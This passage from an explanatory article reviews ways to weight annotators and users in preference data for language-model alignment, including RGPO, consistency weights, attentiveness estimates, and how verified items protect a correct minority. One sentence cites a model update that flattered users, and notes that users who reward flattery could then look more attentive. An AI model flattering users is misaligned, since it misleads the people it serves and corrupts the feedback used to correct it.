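Some methods weight each comparison as well as each annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO estimates annotators' reliability with EM, infers which answer in each pair is probably better, and drops the pairs that remain ambiguous. During training, it gives more weight to the pairs with the strongest consensus.

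RGPO needs several labels per pair and annotator identifiers, which MultiPref has. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO does better on alignment benchmarks than widely used methods. Performance dropped when they removed the consensus weighting, so the weighting helps beyond choosing better pairs. They also compared RGPO with keeping only the MultiPref labels that annotators were confident about, and they argue that estimating reliability is more principled. A possible drawback is that the model learns less from close pairs.

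Another option is to weight each label by how consistently the annotator answers repeated questions. The usual loss becomes −w × log P, where w is higher for more consistent annotators. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown that this improves reward models.

Repeating questions gives better grounds for lowering an annotator's weight than for assigning a high one. If the repeated answers are independent, an annotator with 68% self-consistency can be at most 80% accurate, which limits their weight to 1.39. Self-consistency of 82% raises the limit to 2.20, and perfect self-consistency sets no limit.

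### Judging the judgment of ordinary users

The choices of a chatbot's users are harder to weight, because the company can't easily give them test items or ask them the same question twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users will choose each about equally often.

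If the population prefers the stronger model on a share m of prompts, a user with attentiveness a picks it with probability

1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Suppose m is 0.74. In 50 comparisons, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 will pick the stronger model about 37 times, and one with 0.2 will pick it about 27 times. That difference is usually enough to tell the users apart. If the models are equally good, both users will pick each model about 25 times, so we can't tell from their choices who is more attentive.

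Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness with EM, removed the 20% who seemed least attentive, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the remaining users' data. They then measured how often its answers beat those of the model before DPO.

| Share preferring the stronger model | All users | After removing the least attentive | Removing users by their true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
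| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The users in this experiment were simulated, with attentive choices taken from a reward model and careless ones generated at random. The data therefore fitted Cai and Li's assumptions, but real users may not fit them. For example, someone who mostly sends greetings may find both models equally good, and would look careless even if they read the answers closely. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kind of prompts they send.

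The method could also favor the wrong users. If the supposedly stronger model is the more flattering one, as in the GPT-4o update, users who reward flattery will look more attentive than those who object to it.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data it needs | Gain on trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Several labels per item and annotator identifiers | 1.5 to 6.7 points over majority voting where annotators varied in quality |
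| Crowd-BT | Repeated comparisons of the same answers and identifiers | None; it ranks fixed items |
| REALM | Identifiers and a fixed set of labels; one label per item is enough | 2.9 points on average over the best alternative, on classification tasks with mixed annotators |
| RE-PO | Preference pairs and identifiers | 3.0 and 4.4 points in win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Annotator-specific slope | Identifiers and pairs with a range of score gaps | None reported in Liu and colleagues' survey |
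| PEBS | Numerical ratings, at least five per person | 8.8 and 12.9 points on held-out pairs, after relabeling and retraining |
| RGPO | Several labels per pair and identifiers | Better benchmark results than common methods |
| Consistency weights | Repeated questions | Untested |
| Users as Annotators | Answers from two unequal models and many choices per user | 1 to 6 points in win rate, with simulated users |

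The gains were measured on different tests, so they don't show which method is best. The evidence for RE-PO is the most relevant to a developer with ordinary preference pairs and annotator identifiers.

### Conformity and the correct minority

One objection to these methods is that they reward agreement and give less weight to annotators who are right when most are wrong. The objection holds for questions of taste, where lowering the weight of someone who prefers short answers discounts a real preference. Ghiasvand and colleagues say that REALM is meant for disagreement caused by differences in reliability, where a correct label exists. If the labels are supposed to show what the public wants, each person should count equally.

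On factual questions, reliability weighting can protect a minority better than a majority vote can. Weighting selected Kim and Lee's label for pair 8, although three people disagreed, because the labels on the other pairs suggested that Kim and Lee were more reliable. But this works only if the annotators in the majority don't make the same errors on those other pairs.

Suppose a specialist is right on 90% of pairs, and four other annotators always choose the more confident answer, which is the better one 60% of the time. The specialist then agrees with the four on only 58% of pairs. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the four are always right and the specialist is right 58% of the time. It therefore gives the specialist less weight than majority voting, which would count the specialist as one vote in five.

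Ghiasvand and colleagues saw a similar failure in simulations where one reliable annotator and two unreliable ones labeled every question. A model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19% on one set of four-option science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, while REALM reached 57%. REALM probably did better partly because Flan-T5 could already answer some of the questions correctly, so labels that matched its answers looked more reliable. This helps where the model is right, but an expert who corrects a mistake the model shares with the crowd would still look unreliable.

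A few items with verified answers can reverse this. If the developer checks the answers to 50 randomly chosen pairs, the specialist will be right on about 45 and each of the other four on about 30. The plausible ranges for their true accuracies are 79% to 96% and 46% to 72%, which don't overlap. The checked pairs also expose the shared shortcut. If the four made errors independently, they would all be wrong on about one of the 50 pairs, but they are all wrong on the same 20, so the developer should count them as one vote.

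The developer has to keep using the checked items as the standard. Using them only as a starting point for EM isn't enough, because the method still assumes independent errors. With starting accuracies of 90% for the specialist and 60% for each of the four, the specialist's weight of 2.20 exceeds the four's combined 1.62. After one round on the unchecked pairs, the estimates move to 84% and 72%, which gives the specialist a weight of 1.63 and the four a combined 3.75, so the labels follow the shortcut again. Fixing each person's accuracy at its value on the checked items prevents this.

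The verified answers to test questions should come from evidence, such as running the code or reading the prescribing information. Otherwise, the test only measures how often annotators agree with the person who wrote the answer key. Each subject also needs its own test questions.

Cai and Li's method needs a similar anchor, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if the population prefers that model on 60% of prompts, or mostly careless, if everyone who pays attention prefers it. Cai and Li estimate that a few dozen pairs labeled by engineers or language experts are enough to determine the share of prompts on which the population prefers the stronger model. With 40 pairs, the estimated share could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. An error that large would change every user's estimated attentiveness but not how users rank,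 as long as the share is the same for everyone, so the developer could still remove the least attentive fifth.
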